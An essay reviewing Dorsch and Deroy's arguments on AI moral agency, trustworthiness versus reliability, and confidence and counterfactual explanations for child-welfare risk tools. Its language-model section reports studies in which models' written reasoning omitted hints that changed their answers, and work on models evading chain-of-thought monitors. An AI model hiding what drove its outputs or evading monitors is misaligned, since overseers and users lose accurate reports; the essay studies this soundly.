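Dorsch and Deroy take their account of moral rationality from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard describes the elaborate ritual two dogs go through when they meet on neutral ground. The ritual follows regular patterns, which he thinks evolved because they help dogs coordinate. The dogs never decided to behave this way, but in a special sense they follow norms.

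Gibbard explains this with two psychological systems. The first is emotional, and humans share it with dogs. Internalising a norm means having a motivational tendency to act on the pattern it prescribes, and emotions supply the motivation. The second is conceptual, and he thinks it depends on language and on thinking in propositions. It lets a person think about a norm as a norm and decide whether to follow it.

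Thinking about a norm as a norm includes understanding that it could be wrong for the situation, just as thinking about a belief as a belief includes understanding that it could be false. Philosophers call this capacity metarepresentation. A screener whose office treats a parent's criminal record as a warning sign can follow that policy for years, then feel uneasy about applying it to a decade-old prison term and conclude that it is unfair in this case. A statistical model applies whatever weight its training gave the record.

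Dorsch and Deroy conclude from Gibbard's account that a rule becomes a norm only for someone who feels or understands it. They contrast Jupiter, whose motion follows the laws of physics, with a child who chooses not to steal because stealing is wrong. A system that updates its model according to operational rules is closer to Jupiter than to the child, and animals fall somewhere between the two.

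They then argue that AI has neither system. On the conceptual side, they say the AI of 2024 was far from the reflective self-knowledge that metarepresentation is often thought to make possible. On the emotional side, they rely on the common view that emotions have several essential components, one of which is physiological. Emotion in this sense requires an internal bodily state that the creature must regulate to survive, and AI systems have no metabolism. They concede that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, might describe an artificial equivalent, but they doubt this would show that the machine had feelings.

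One step in the argument needs more support than they give it. They say that either of Gibbard's two systems is enough for normative behaviour. To show that AI cannot respond to norms, they need the stronger claim that nothing else would be enough. They do assert this, but studying humans and dogs can only show how humans and dogs respond to norms. A critic could accept everything Gibbard says about animals and still think that a machine might do so in some third way.

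The condition is also only a minimum. Dogs feel norms, on Gibbard's account, but we do not hold them morally responsible. So an AI system with something like emotions would face one fewer obstacle to full partnership, but would not necessarily be a full partner.

### Objections to the argument

**Minimal moral agency.** Floridi and Sanders set a low bar for agency. As Schmidt and Loidolt summarise it, an agent can change its state in response to a stimulus, change its state without one, or adapt the rules by which its states change. Many AI systems meet this standard, but that does little to weaken Dorsch and Deroy's argument, because they accept that AI systems are moral agents in a minimal sense and deny only that the systems are responsible.

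A stronger objection would be that the first premise is too strict, because a partner needs only to be accountable, in the sense of correcting its mistakes, and not responsible. But by that standard, a spam filter that learns from the messages its user marks as not spam would also be a partner, and the term would no longer distinguish partners from other adaptive software.

**Groups without feelings.** Theorists of group agency, such as Christian List and Philip Pettit, often treat corporations as moral agents, although a corporation is not conscious as a group. If they are right, a responsible agent does not need feelings of its own. Defenders of the second premise can answer that a corporation has members who feel and understand norms on its behalf. An AI system has no such members, although it may belong to an organisation that has them.

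Some philosophers think that AI systems can have obligations without having minds. Simion and Kelp trace a machine's obligations to its function. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and a system that diagnoses cancer ought, in a similar sense, to identify tumours correctly. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks this explains the diagnostic case elegantly but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with functions other than representing the world. Another proposal is that obligations come from social practices, so a system that takes on part of a screener's role inherits some of the norms that govern the role.

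These accounts make sense of the idea that a machine can fall short of what it ought to do, but they offer less support for treating it as a full partner. A failing heart does not do what it ought to, but nobody blames it, and the proposal based on social practices explicitly does not require AI systems to be capable of moral responsibility. The accounts do cast doubt on Dorsch and Deroy's further claim that only a morally rational being can be trustworthy. If trustworthiness means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and machines have obligations of their own kind, then a machine could be trustworthy without being morally rational.

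Philosophers usually divide interactions between humans into intentional action and mere behaviour, and assume that everything machines do is mere behaviour. Strasser (2023) proposes an "AI-stance" for interactions that fit neither category, partly to avoid accidentally crediting machines with full moral agency. "Quasi-partner" describes much the same middle ground.

The third premise is easy to accept for a tool that produces a number from 1 to 20, but it is harder to defend for language models. Gibbard ties the conceptual system to language, and these models can discuss norms fluently. If asked whether a prison term from ten years ago should count against a father, a model can state the norm behind the practice, describe a case where it would be unfair, and propose an exception. This looks very much like treating a norm as something that might not fit.

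Dorsch and Deroy partly anticipate this by saying that developers could fine-tune a system to write summaries that look like reasons, without the system having any capacity for metarepresentation. A model trained on human writing might produce fluent moral talk whether or not it understands, so such talk is weak evidence of understanding. But this does not show that the model lacks understanding.

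A better test would check whether the system applies the norm consistently. If a model's output states that old convictions should not count, the test would check whether the model disregards them when it assesses a family, even when the file describes the conviction in different words or a user pushes for the opposite result. Consistent success would be much better evidence of understanding than an eloquent answer, although a sceptic could still say that understanding involves more than consistent behaviour.

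The problem is harder for Dorsch and Deroy because they say a norm has to be felt *or* understood, so a model that understood norms would meet the condition even if it felt nothing. They could require both, to exclude a machine that understands norms but does not care about them, but that would be a stricter theory than the one they draw from Gibbard.

Their point about blame may support their case better. If a user scolds a language model for bad advice, it will probably apologise. But unless the system stores the exchange or its developers use it in later training, the criticism does not change the model that the next user meets, and nothing like a conscience has learned from the mistake. This reason for denying responsibility does not depend on whether the model understood the criticism, though it would weaken if systems came to retain what they learned from being corrected.

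Dorsch does not regard the conclusion as permanent. He and Deroy wrote that AI might one day acquire the capacity to reflect, and Dorsch lists a forthcoming article in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, *Why AI Cannot Be a Bona Fide Moral Agent (Yet)*. Its subtitle ends with "Giving a Damn", which recalls the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. The phrase suggests that the article emphasizes caring about norms more than understanding them.

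*Mindshaping and AI* (Dorsch, 2025) considers how an AI system might later become a full partner. Mindshaping is the process by which people shape one another's minds to fit shared expectations, for example through teaching, praise and blame. A social robot shaped in this way might learn to represent psychological states and regulate itself by norms, and so meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. Dorsch also warns that such a being would need care and would compete for caregiving resources. A county that wanted better risk scores would have little reason to create one.

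### What moral trust is for

Even if developers could build a morally rational machine, Dorsch and Deroy think that professionals would not need it. They start from a rough consensus among philosophers that trustworthiness is reliability plus something else, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier says goodwill, Russell Hardin says that the trusted person makes our interests part of her own, and Bernd Lahno says emotional sensitivity to moral values. Dorsch and Deroy think these answers share the idea that anyone who trusts is making a moral judgement about the person she trusts.

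That judgement can override reliability. A reliable cousin is a good choice to collect you from the airport. But if you learn he is dishonest, his reliability may count against him, because you can rely on him to behave badly.

Dorsch and Deroy use a haircut to show what moral trust adds. Suppose you ask someone you live with, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours. They have no record of success or failure, so you cannot call them reliable. You may still let them try, because you know they will be careful out of respect for how you would feel. Trust bridges the gap between what you know about their skill and what you ought to know before handing them the scissors. This trust tends to work because good people often make an effort, and effort sometimes makes up for inexperience.

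They argue that no such gap needs to arise with an AI system trained on cases whose outcomes are known. Its developers can test it and report how well it does. The screener has a different problem, which is that a tool with a good record may still be wrong about the call in front of her.

If a morally perfect person replaced the Allegheny tool, read the same files and gave a score of 18, the screener could not tell from her goodness whether 18 was correct. To get the score right, she would need to know what predicts harm to children, and an amoral statistician might know more about that than she would.

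Dorsch and Deroy consider two ways moral capacities might still help. A system could report the norm behind its score, for instance that good parents ought not to have criminal records. The screener could then reject the score if she thought the norm unfair. But a system can display that sentence without grasping it as a norm. A system with emotions could instead report that fear rather than sadness lay behind a score of 15. The screener would then have to find out what the system was afraid of, which a plain explanation would have told her directly.

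This seems right about the content of advice, but a good character also affects how a person gives it. A conscientious colleague volunteers her doubts, admits when a case is outside her experience and does not hide her mistakes. Dorsch and Deroy can reply that software can display its uncertainty too. But we believe a colleague partly because we rely on her honesty, whereas with software someone has to check that the stated uncertainty matches the results.

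They base their Principle of the Non-equivalence of Trustworthiness and Reliability on this argument. Under this principle, "trustworthy" is appropriate only where "reliable" would lose some of the meaning. That rules out "a trustworthy thermometer" but allows "a trustworthy accountant", because we expect an accountant to be honest as well as competent. They think the choice of word matters because calling AI trustworthy when it is not spreads misinformation and could eventually damage trust in science.

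People have long called swords and horses "trusty" without being misled into believing that swords have consciences. The word is more likely to mislead when applied to AI, because AI takes over parts of jobs that people do, and we judge the people in those jobs morally.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, argues that if only agents with the right moral capacities can be trusted, then perhaps only they can be distrusted, and we lose a useful way of criticising machines. For example, "unreliable" does not quite describe a shopping assistant that consistently recommends whatever earns its owner the most commission, because it does its owner's work very reliably. Dorsch and Deroy would presumably say that we should distrust the company that owns it, which is sensible when users know who the company is and what it wants.

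### The limits of reliability scores

Dorsch and Deroy say that a screener can calibrate her reliance by looking at reliability scores. One that they mention is the F1-score, which combines two measures of a system that sorts cases into classes. Precision is the share of the cases it flagged that it was right to flag. Recall is the share of all the cases it should have flagged that it did flag. The F1-score is their harmonic mean:

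$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a tool flags 100 calls, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 20 that it should have flagged, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1-score is about 0.67.

Dorsch and Deroy mistakenly write that the F1-score is "also known as" model confidence. The F1-score describes a system's performance on a whole set of test cases, so the screener would see the same score, 0.67, next to every call. The score can help a county decide whether to buy the tool. To decide whether to follow the tool on a particular call, the screener needs the probability that its output for that call is correct. Dorsch and Deroy describe this kind of probability when they imagine a tool that is 80 percent confident about one case and 20 percent confident about another.

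A short commentary in *Philosophy & Technology* later in 2024 accepts that professionals should use reliability scores wherever they can, and disputes only the claim that morally trustworthy AI would be unnecessary. Scores come from past data, and the case at hand always differs from that data in some way. The training data may be old, or contain too few families of a certain kind, or include no examples of people trying to fool the system. A high score on the test set is then weaker evidence that the system is reliable in the current case than it seems to be.

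Someone also has to choose which scores to report, and that choice can be biased even if each score is accurate. A vendor could advertise high recall and omit low precision. The user can deal with this by trusting the engineers and regulators who chose the scores, or by judging how well the legal system and the market usually identify good scores. The commentary adds that if the system itself were sensitive to moral norms, knowing this would give the user some additional reassurance.

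The first half of this argument is convincing. It also applies to the machine's confidence in individual cases, since developers use past cases to check whether that confidence is calibrated. The second half is weaker, because a perfectly moral machine could be as unaware as its developers that the population had changed since they trained it. The user would also need evidence that the machine was moral, which is probably harder to get than evidence that it is accurate.

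The commentary has a stronger case with generative AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Developers can publish these models' accuracy on standard tests, but people use them for many purposes that no test covers. Users then have to decide whether to rely on a model for something it may never have been tested on, which makes their situation much closer to the haircut than the Allegheny tool is.

Dorsch and Deroy said that using AI in novel situations without the required training would be a bad idea and violate ethical codes. The commentary agrees that nobody should use an untested general system for high-stakes classification when suitable data exist. But it doubts that people will avoid using AI in all other novel situations, especially since they often cannot tell in advance how high the stakes of an open-ended task are.

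Dorsch and Deroy could answer this with a distinction they make in a footnote, between being reliable at a task, such as cutting hair, and being reliable at conforming to moral norms. Researchers could test a language model for the second kind of reliability by checking, across many tasks, how often it admits ignorance or refuses to invent a source. A good record would give users some reason to rely on the model in a new task, and they could call that record "reliably honest behaviour" without attributing a conscience to the model. But it would not show whether the model was competent at the new task, just as someone you live with may be honest but have no experience of cutting hair.

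### From reliability to epistemic trust

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* recommends reliability without moral trust, but a footnote allows for a position in between. Dorsch and Deroy write that one might restrict trust to matters of knowledge and argue that trusting an AI system solely as an epistemic source or tool is potentially justified. They cite the philosopher Ramón Alvarado for this idea, then set it aside and say that "trust" will mean only moral trust from then on.

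The idea from the footnote later became central, first in Dorsch and Moll's theory and then in Moll and Dorsch's 2025 review, which has "Epistemic Trustworthiness" in its subtitle. Dorsch now lists a forthcoming paper with Moll and Deroy, *Why We Need Epistemically, Not Morally, Trustworthy AI*, in the same journal as the original article and the commentary. The later work still rejects moral trust but uses the word "trustworthy" again, now in a specifically epistemic sense.

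The term "quasi-partnership" covers both the system's reliability and the user's attitude toward the system, which is justified when the user has evidence that the system is competent. *Credible LLMs* similarly distinguishes credibility from trustworthiness and says that language models acting as advisers should have both.

Changing the term does not by itself answer the commentary. Epistemic trust rests on competence, so it can extend only as far as the evidence of competence. The commentary sees a role for moral trust exactly where that evidence ends. The forthcoming paper's subtitle mentions collective accountability, which hints at a different way to close the gap, through the people and institutions around the system. That would resemble the commentary's suggestion that users could trust engineers and regulators to pick the right scores.

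### Does the word "trustworthy" change anything?

The principle about language assumes word choice affects how people think. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested this with AI that assists drivers. They chose this kind of AI because earlier studies had mostly used self-driving cars with human-like features, which might push people towards moral judgements regardless of the label.

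In June 2024 the researchers recruited 617 people online and kept 478 after excluding those who failed a language or attention check or fell outside the age range. Each participant read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judged three short driving scenarios. They also rated eight statements about automotive AI, based on a standard questionnaire about whether people accept a new technology.

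Dorsch and Deroy preregistered their predictions, guided by the literature and a pilot with 43 people. They expected the "trustworthy" group to hold the AI less accountable and to blame it less, but neither happened.

| Average rating in the scenarios | "Trustworthy" group | "Reliable" group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.292 |
| AI blameworthiness | 3.50 | 3.52 | 0.739 |
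| Confidence in driving with the AI | 3.42 | 3.50 | 0.207 |
| Confidence in learning to drive with it | 3.52 | 3.59 | 0.285 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The results also make large effects unlikely. For accountability, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.18 on a five-point scale, so any true difference is probably less than a fifth of a point. The total questionnaire score did not differ significantly either (p = 0.335).

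Two of the eight statements did show a difference. People in the "trustworthy" group agreed more that learning to use automotive AI would be easy (p = 0.048) and that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). If the label has no effect and the tests are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the eight p-values will fall below 0.05. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006, and only the well-being result falls below it.

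Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge another problem with the result about well-being. The "trustworthy" group read that such AI "should care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles". Participants who then agreed that the AI cares may have been repeating the text. A fairer test would change only the word "trustworthy" and keep the rest of the text the same.

Still, the pattern bears on whether people distinguish epistemic trust from moral trust. The label raised agreement that the AI cares, but had no detectable effect on agreement that it is competent in its area of expertise (p = 0.795). If other studies found the same, calling a system trustworthy would encourage a moral judgement about it without making people think it more competent, as Dorsch and Deroy feared. The evidence is thin, because the label had no significant effect on two other statements about the AI's intentions,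 that it does not abuse its advantage over users and that it serves their interests.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". The experiment supports this for drivers' acceptance of the technology, but it found no effect on blame, which suggests that the word "trustworthy" does less harm than one might have feared. Because every participant read one label or the other, the experiment cannot show how people judge AI without a label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, included that comparison and found that people rated unlabelled products much like products labelled as having an intermediate level of trustworthiness. People apparently consider AI products fairly trustworthy even without a label.

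## Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

If changing the label on an AI system has little effect, what the system displays about each case probably matters more. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to understand their capabilities and limitations, but it leaves open how much is enough. Dorsch and Moll offer the RCC approach as an answer and turn it into a template. In slightly simplified wording:

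> Do A (confidence *x*) because P. If P were false, confidence in A would drop to *y*, and the recommendation would be B (confidence *z*).

A and B are actions, P is a fact about the case, and the three confidences are percentages.

### The template applied to a child welfare call

Dorsch and Deroy supply most of the numbers for an example. They imagine that the Allegheny tool gives a family a score of 18 out of 20, with a reliability of 90 out of 100, and explains this by a parent's recent substance abuse charge. Without the charge, the reliability of a score of 18 would drop to 20 percent. If the only options are to investigate or not, the completed template reads:

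> Investigate (confidence 90) because a parent has a recent substance abuse charge. Without the charge, confidence in investigating would drop to 20, and the recommendation would be not to investigate (confidence 80).

A screener who knows that the charge belongs to another man with the same name could use this to see that the advice depends on a mistake and that a corrected file would have produced the opposite advice.

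In Dorsch and Deroy's version, the figure of 20 percent applies to the score of 18 for an imaginary family whose file is the same except for the charge. It doesn't measure doubt about the real family. The other 80 percent could fall anywhere on the scale, so the imaginary family might score 17, which is barely lower, or 5, which would suggest a very different decision. The figure describes how the model's output depends on the file. Because the model has only learned that such charges tend to go with removals, the figure doesn't mean that the children would be safer if prosecutors dropped the charge.

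It is less clear what would make a score of 18 correct, because the score is a ranking and nothing that later happens to a child can confirm it. The probability of removal can be checked against events, but only about half of the highest-risk children whose cases staff investigated entered foster care, so a calibrated figure would be nearer 50% than 90%. Dorsch and Deroy note that the tool uses logistic regression, which already produces such a probability. A second number would add information only if it measured something else, such as how much the score would change if developers retrained the model on a different sample of families.

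Attaching confidence to a recommendation rather than to a score creates a different problem, because an action is not true or false. Whether to investigate depends on the probability *p* that a child is in danger and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the county should investigate whenever 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20 percent. A tool that estimates the probability of danger at 30 percent should then recommend an investigation, but "investigate (confidence 30)" looks like advice that can be ignored. Displaying the probability of danger and the county's chosen threshold separately would be clearer.

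### What counts as a reason

Dorsch and Moll think a good explanation helps the professional find reasons for the beliefs that matter to her decision, such as the belief that the prediction is correct. They call the ability to find such reasons "epistemic discernment". A bar of length 0.31 next to a variable name gives a child-welfare screener little help with this. The statement "A parent was charged with a drug offence last month" helps more, because she already has views about how such charges bear on a child's safety and can check whether the charge is real.

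Peleška and Krutský report that Dorsch's talk emphasised the stability of reasons, which lets people predict what will happen in similar situations. He also pointed out that the discussion lacks any normative element, which makes it harder to say what a reason is. This gap matters because "because" can introduce either what caused the model's output or what should influence the screener's decision. Suppose a model rates a family as riskier because the mother has used public mental health services. That explains the output and may even help predict removals, but a screener could reasonably think that asking for help should not count against a parent. The display has to give her the explanation, and she has to judge whether it is a good reason.

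Anchors, the method for generating if-then rules, finds a few facts that are enough to fix the model's output. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, describes a search for the shortest rule with high precision. To estimate precision, the software keeps the facts in the rule fixed, varies the other facts at random, runs the model on each variation and counts how often the output stays the same. In the notation of *MAnchors* (2025):

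$$\text{Precision}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x(\cdot \mid r)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big]$$

Here *x* is the real case, *z* is a variation that satisfies rule *r*, and *f* is the model. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives both cases the same output and 0 otherwise. If the rule is "three or more reports in two years, and a child under four", and the model flags 960 of 1,000 variations that satisfy it, the precision is about 0.96.

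A rule also has a coverage, the share of all cases it applies to. Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably meet a chosen level of precision. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes a positive restaurant review in which four words together have a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

Dorsch and Moll argue that such rules work as reasons because they invite modus ponens, the basic inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". But Q here is that the tool flags the call, not that the child is in danger. An anchor's precision measures its agreement with the tool's output, so an anchor could be perfectly precise even if the tool were wrong about every call of a certain kind. The rule shows the screener what the output depended on, but she has to work out for herself what that means for the child.

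The rules are also least helpful in borderline cases. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which used Anchors to explain an astronomical classifier, warns that rules near the boundary between two outputs can become complicated or cover very few cases. A screener deciding a borderline case might get a rule with eight conditions that applies to almost nobody else.

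Prototypes supply a reason by comparing the case with a similar one. In one experiment that Dorsch and Moll review, a display about a film review gave "Routine and rather silly" as the most similar prototype, with a similarity of 9.96 out of 10. They compare this to a doctor recalling patients with similar symptoms, or a lawyer citing a precedent. For a child welfare call, a prototype could include what later happened to the earlier family. This information would be especially valuable because, unlike an anchor, which only describes the model, it is a fact about the world.

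The similarity score is the weak point, because two families can match on a hundred administrative variables and still differ in that one has a grandmother next door. Lawyers argue about whether a precedent is similar in the ways that matter. A screener would have to see enough of the earlier case to do the same, which could conflict with the earlier family's privacy.

### Searching for the smallest change

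An anchor cannot supply the second half of the template, the counterfactual. The rule "if there is a charge, the tool flags the call" implies nothing about calls without a charge, and Dorsch and Moll point out that assuming otherwise is a well-known fallacy. Finding the counterfactual takes a separate search. *RACCER* (2023) repeats the usual definition of the problem: given that a model outputs A for certain features, how could the features change so that it outputs B?

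Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the search its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In simplified notation, the software looks for an altered case *x′* that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L(x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x') - t\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part penalises an altered case whose predicted probability *f(x′)* is far from a target *t*, and the second part, *d*, penalises distance from the real case. The weight λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close.

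Suppose a model gives a call a probability of 0.90 and flags anything above 0.50, and the designer sets the target at 0.40.

| Change to the file | New probability | Distance | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| One fewer earlier report | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.73 |
| No substance abuse charge | 0.20 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| No charge and two fewer reports | 0.08 | 2 | 2.10 | 3.02 |

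With λ at 1, the option with the lowest loss is to change nothing, which gives no explanation. The software therefore raises λ until the option with the lowest loss crosses the threshold. With λ at 10, that option is removing the charge, so it becomes the counterfactual.

Le and colleagues applied the same idea to confidence in a 2022 experiment that Dorsch and Moll discuss. Their loss function balanced the size of the change against the desired shift in the model's confidence. In one case, changing a person's marital status from "Married" to "Divorced" sharply reduced the model's confidence in its prediction of their income. This is useful for understanding the model, but it is poor advice for the person because a divorce does not by itself change anyone's salary.

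The template uses one fact P as both the reason and the thing to change, but sometimes no single fact can be both. Suppose a charge and a string of earlier reports would each be enough for the tool to flag a call. The charge is a good reason for the flag, but deleting it changes almost nothing because the reports remain. The designer could name both facts together, or could state on the display that no single correction would alter the advice. This would be useful to a screener who was about to spend an hour checking the charge.

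The distances in the table are invented, but any designer has to decide whether a criminal charge is a bigger change than an earlier report, and by how much. A common method divides each difference by how much that feature varies in the data. This puts years and reports on one scale, but it does not show that the scale is right. Peleška and Krutský raise the same problem about what Dorsch calls "nearby possible worlds", such as one where someone made one more call about the child. They ask how to define "nearby" and how to know in advance which outcome to aim for. Dorsch accepts that these are real difficulties but still thinks counterfactuals are essential.

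The right measure probably depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant wants a change she could make. A screener cannot change a family's past, so she wants to know which errors or gaps in the file would matter. For her, the nearest possibilities are the ones that might well be true, such as that a clerk attached the charge to the wrong person or that one angry relative made all three reports. A search built for screeners would treat a change as small if the record is likely to be wrong, however large the change looks in the data. The county would need to know how often each type of record contains mistakes.

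The altered case also has to make sense. If the software deletes a charge but leaves the jail booking and probation that followed from it, the model evaluates a family that could not exist. The training data contained no families like that, so the model's output is hard to trust. Deleting linked records together avoids the worst of these cases.

### Confidence in one case and across many

Dorsch and Deroy mistakenly equate the F1-score with model confidence, and part of this mistake remains in the later template. In a footnote, Dorsch and Moll correctly separate probabilities for single predictions from global scores such as F1 and recall, and say their argument is neutral about which is best. But they then suggest the system's "precision, recall or accuracy score" as examples of what *x*, *y* and *z* could be. The template cannot work with these global scores. Deleting a charge from one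 family's file does not change how well the system did on thousands of past cases, so *y* would always equal *x*.

Global and individual numbers are related, though. The tool in the earlier F1 example flagged 100 calls, 60 of them correctly. If it flags every call with a probability above 30 percent, it could have given 40 of these calls a probability of 90 percent and the other 60 a probability of 40 percent. If those probabilities are calibrated, about 36 of the first group and 24 of the second are correct, for the same total of 60. A screener who sees only the precision of 0.60 would treat all 100 calls alike, although the tool had separated strong cases from weak ones.

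Peleška and Krutský object that a confidence value for each prediction is often not feasible, since developers calculate most evaluation metrics globally. They are right about the metrics, but many models do produce a probability for each case, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, which Dorsch and Deroy mention. Still, nobody can check such a probability against a single outcome. If a tool gives an 80 percent chance of harm and the child is fine, the tool may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in five children with that score should be fine.

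To measure calibration, researchers therefore group many predictions by their stated confidence and compare each group with how often it was right. Here is an invented test on 200 calls:

| Stated confidence | Calls | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 6 points |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 6 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

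$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of calls in group *b* and *N* is the total, so the result is 0.03, or three percentage points.

A tool can have a low calibration error and still be useless for deciding which calls to question. This tool was right on 140 of the 200 calls, so if it had displayed "70 percent" every time, its calibration error would have been zero. Dorsch and Deroy borrow a distinction from psychology between metacognitive bias, a systematic error in how sure someone is, and metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistakes. A constant 70 percent would have no bias, but it would also have no sensitivity, because it would be the same for correct calls and mistakes.

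The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The varied confidences in the table score 0.202, slightly better than the 0.210 for a constant 70 percent, even though their calibration is worse.

Pooling can also hide errors. A tool might be overconfident about families with short records and underconfident about families with long ones, and the errors would cancel out in the total. A county can check each group separately, but the results are less certain for smaller groups.

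This affects how literally to take the term "quasi-metacognitive machine". Dorsch and Deroy describe a loop in which a system takes its own decisions as input, compares them with an internal model, evaluates the difference and corrects itself. They think many machine learning systems already work this way. Training resembles such a loop, but a logistic regression in use calculates each probability in a single pass and does not re-evaluate it. The people who run the tool have to collect the outcomes, notice that a displayed 90 percent now corresponds to an actual rate of 84 percent, and correct the display.

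A system can display a set of possible answers instead of a single figure. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) builds such sets with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to investigation, 0.30 to a home visit, 0.10 to a referral to services and 0.05 to closing the case. The method scores each answer as one minus its probability and keeps those at or below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.75, the set contains investigation and a home visit.

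The cut-off comes from past cases with known answers. The software calculates the correct answer's score in each case and sorts the scores. With 99 past cases and a target of 90 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The set will contain the correct answer in about 90 percent of new cases, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

That guarantee also holds on average across cases, so the set might contain the right answer 99 percent of the time for easy calls and 60 percent for hard ones. In the strict version of the system, the expert has to choose from the set, so she will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. Even so, in a study with 2,751 people, the strict version led to higher accuracy than one that let people choose something else. But the participants were classifying photographs and had no private knowledge of the kind a screener gains by talking to a caller.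 For a yes-or-no decision, a set is most useful when it contains both answers, because the screener then knows that the model cannot settle the case.

### Faithful explanations

Peleška and Krutský propose a fidelity condition, which researchers often call faithfulness. It would exclude reasons that did not drive the output, as well as generic or overly simple versions of the model's reasoning. A faithful reason can still be a bad one, but the screener can then see that it is bad and reject the advice. If the display instead cites a good reason that played no part in the output, she may accept the advice on grounds that do not support it.

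For an ordinary risk model, the template already contains part of the test. A developer can delete P from the file and run the model again. If the confidence falls from 90 to 20, the charge mattered. If it doesn't change, either other facts were sufficient or the explanation was wrong. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* instead applies Anchors to models that are already interpretable and checks whether Anchors picks out the words that matter most to the prediction.

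A two-line explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model with 126 variables, so faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. One measure is an anchor's precision, the share of variations in which the short rule matches the full model. The condition could require a display to name a fact only if changing it, alone or together with other named facts, would change the output. Peleška and Krutský do not specify a standard this exact, but something like it would make their condition testable.

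### Language models

Given a family's file, a language model can fill in the whole template by itself in a few seconds, writing a recommendation, a reason, a counterfactual and three percentages. Each is generated text, so each needs checking against how the model behaves.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, it gave different grounds for the answer. In child welfare, the equivalent would be a recommendation that changed because of a caller's tone but came with a reason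 about earlier reports.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found another kind of mismatch. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, and had learned to add in a different way.

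Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the percentages may differ for current ones. The results also depend on the task. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is much harder for models to hide what they are doing when the task requires them to work through steps in writing. A recommendation about a family may not be that kind of task, since a model could reach a yes or no with very little written reasoning.

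This suggests that designers should test the counterfactual rather than ask a language model for it. A sentence such as "without the charge, my confidence would be 20 percent" is the model's prediction about itself, and it may be wrong. Designers can remove the charge from the file, run the model many times on both versions and report how often the recommendation changes. This takes more computing time, but the second half of the template would then report a measured result.

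Stated confidence has been unreliable too, at least on hard questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues collected difficult academic questions and asked models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 percent with each answer. The models they tested at the time got most questions wrong, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they kept only questions that earlier models had failed. A model well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on a set chosen that way.

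The way developers score models may be part of the cause. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They propose announcing a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a threshold of 75 percent, an error loses three points, so a model that is right with probability *p* gains *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent. The model therefore scores best by answering when it is sure enough and admitting ignorance otherwise, which is what a professional would want from an adviser.

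### Systems that plan several steps ahead

Dorsch and Moll originally left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because none of the studies they relied on had used it. In their 2025 review, Moll and Dorsch sorted research on explaining such systems by which part of RCC it served. They also compared the difficulty of the tasks, the format of the explanations and how researchers had evaluated them.

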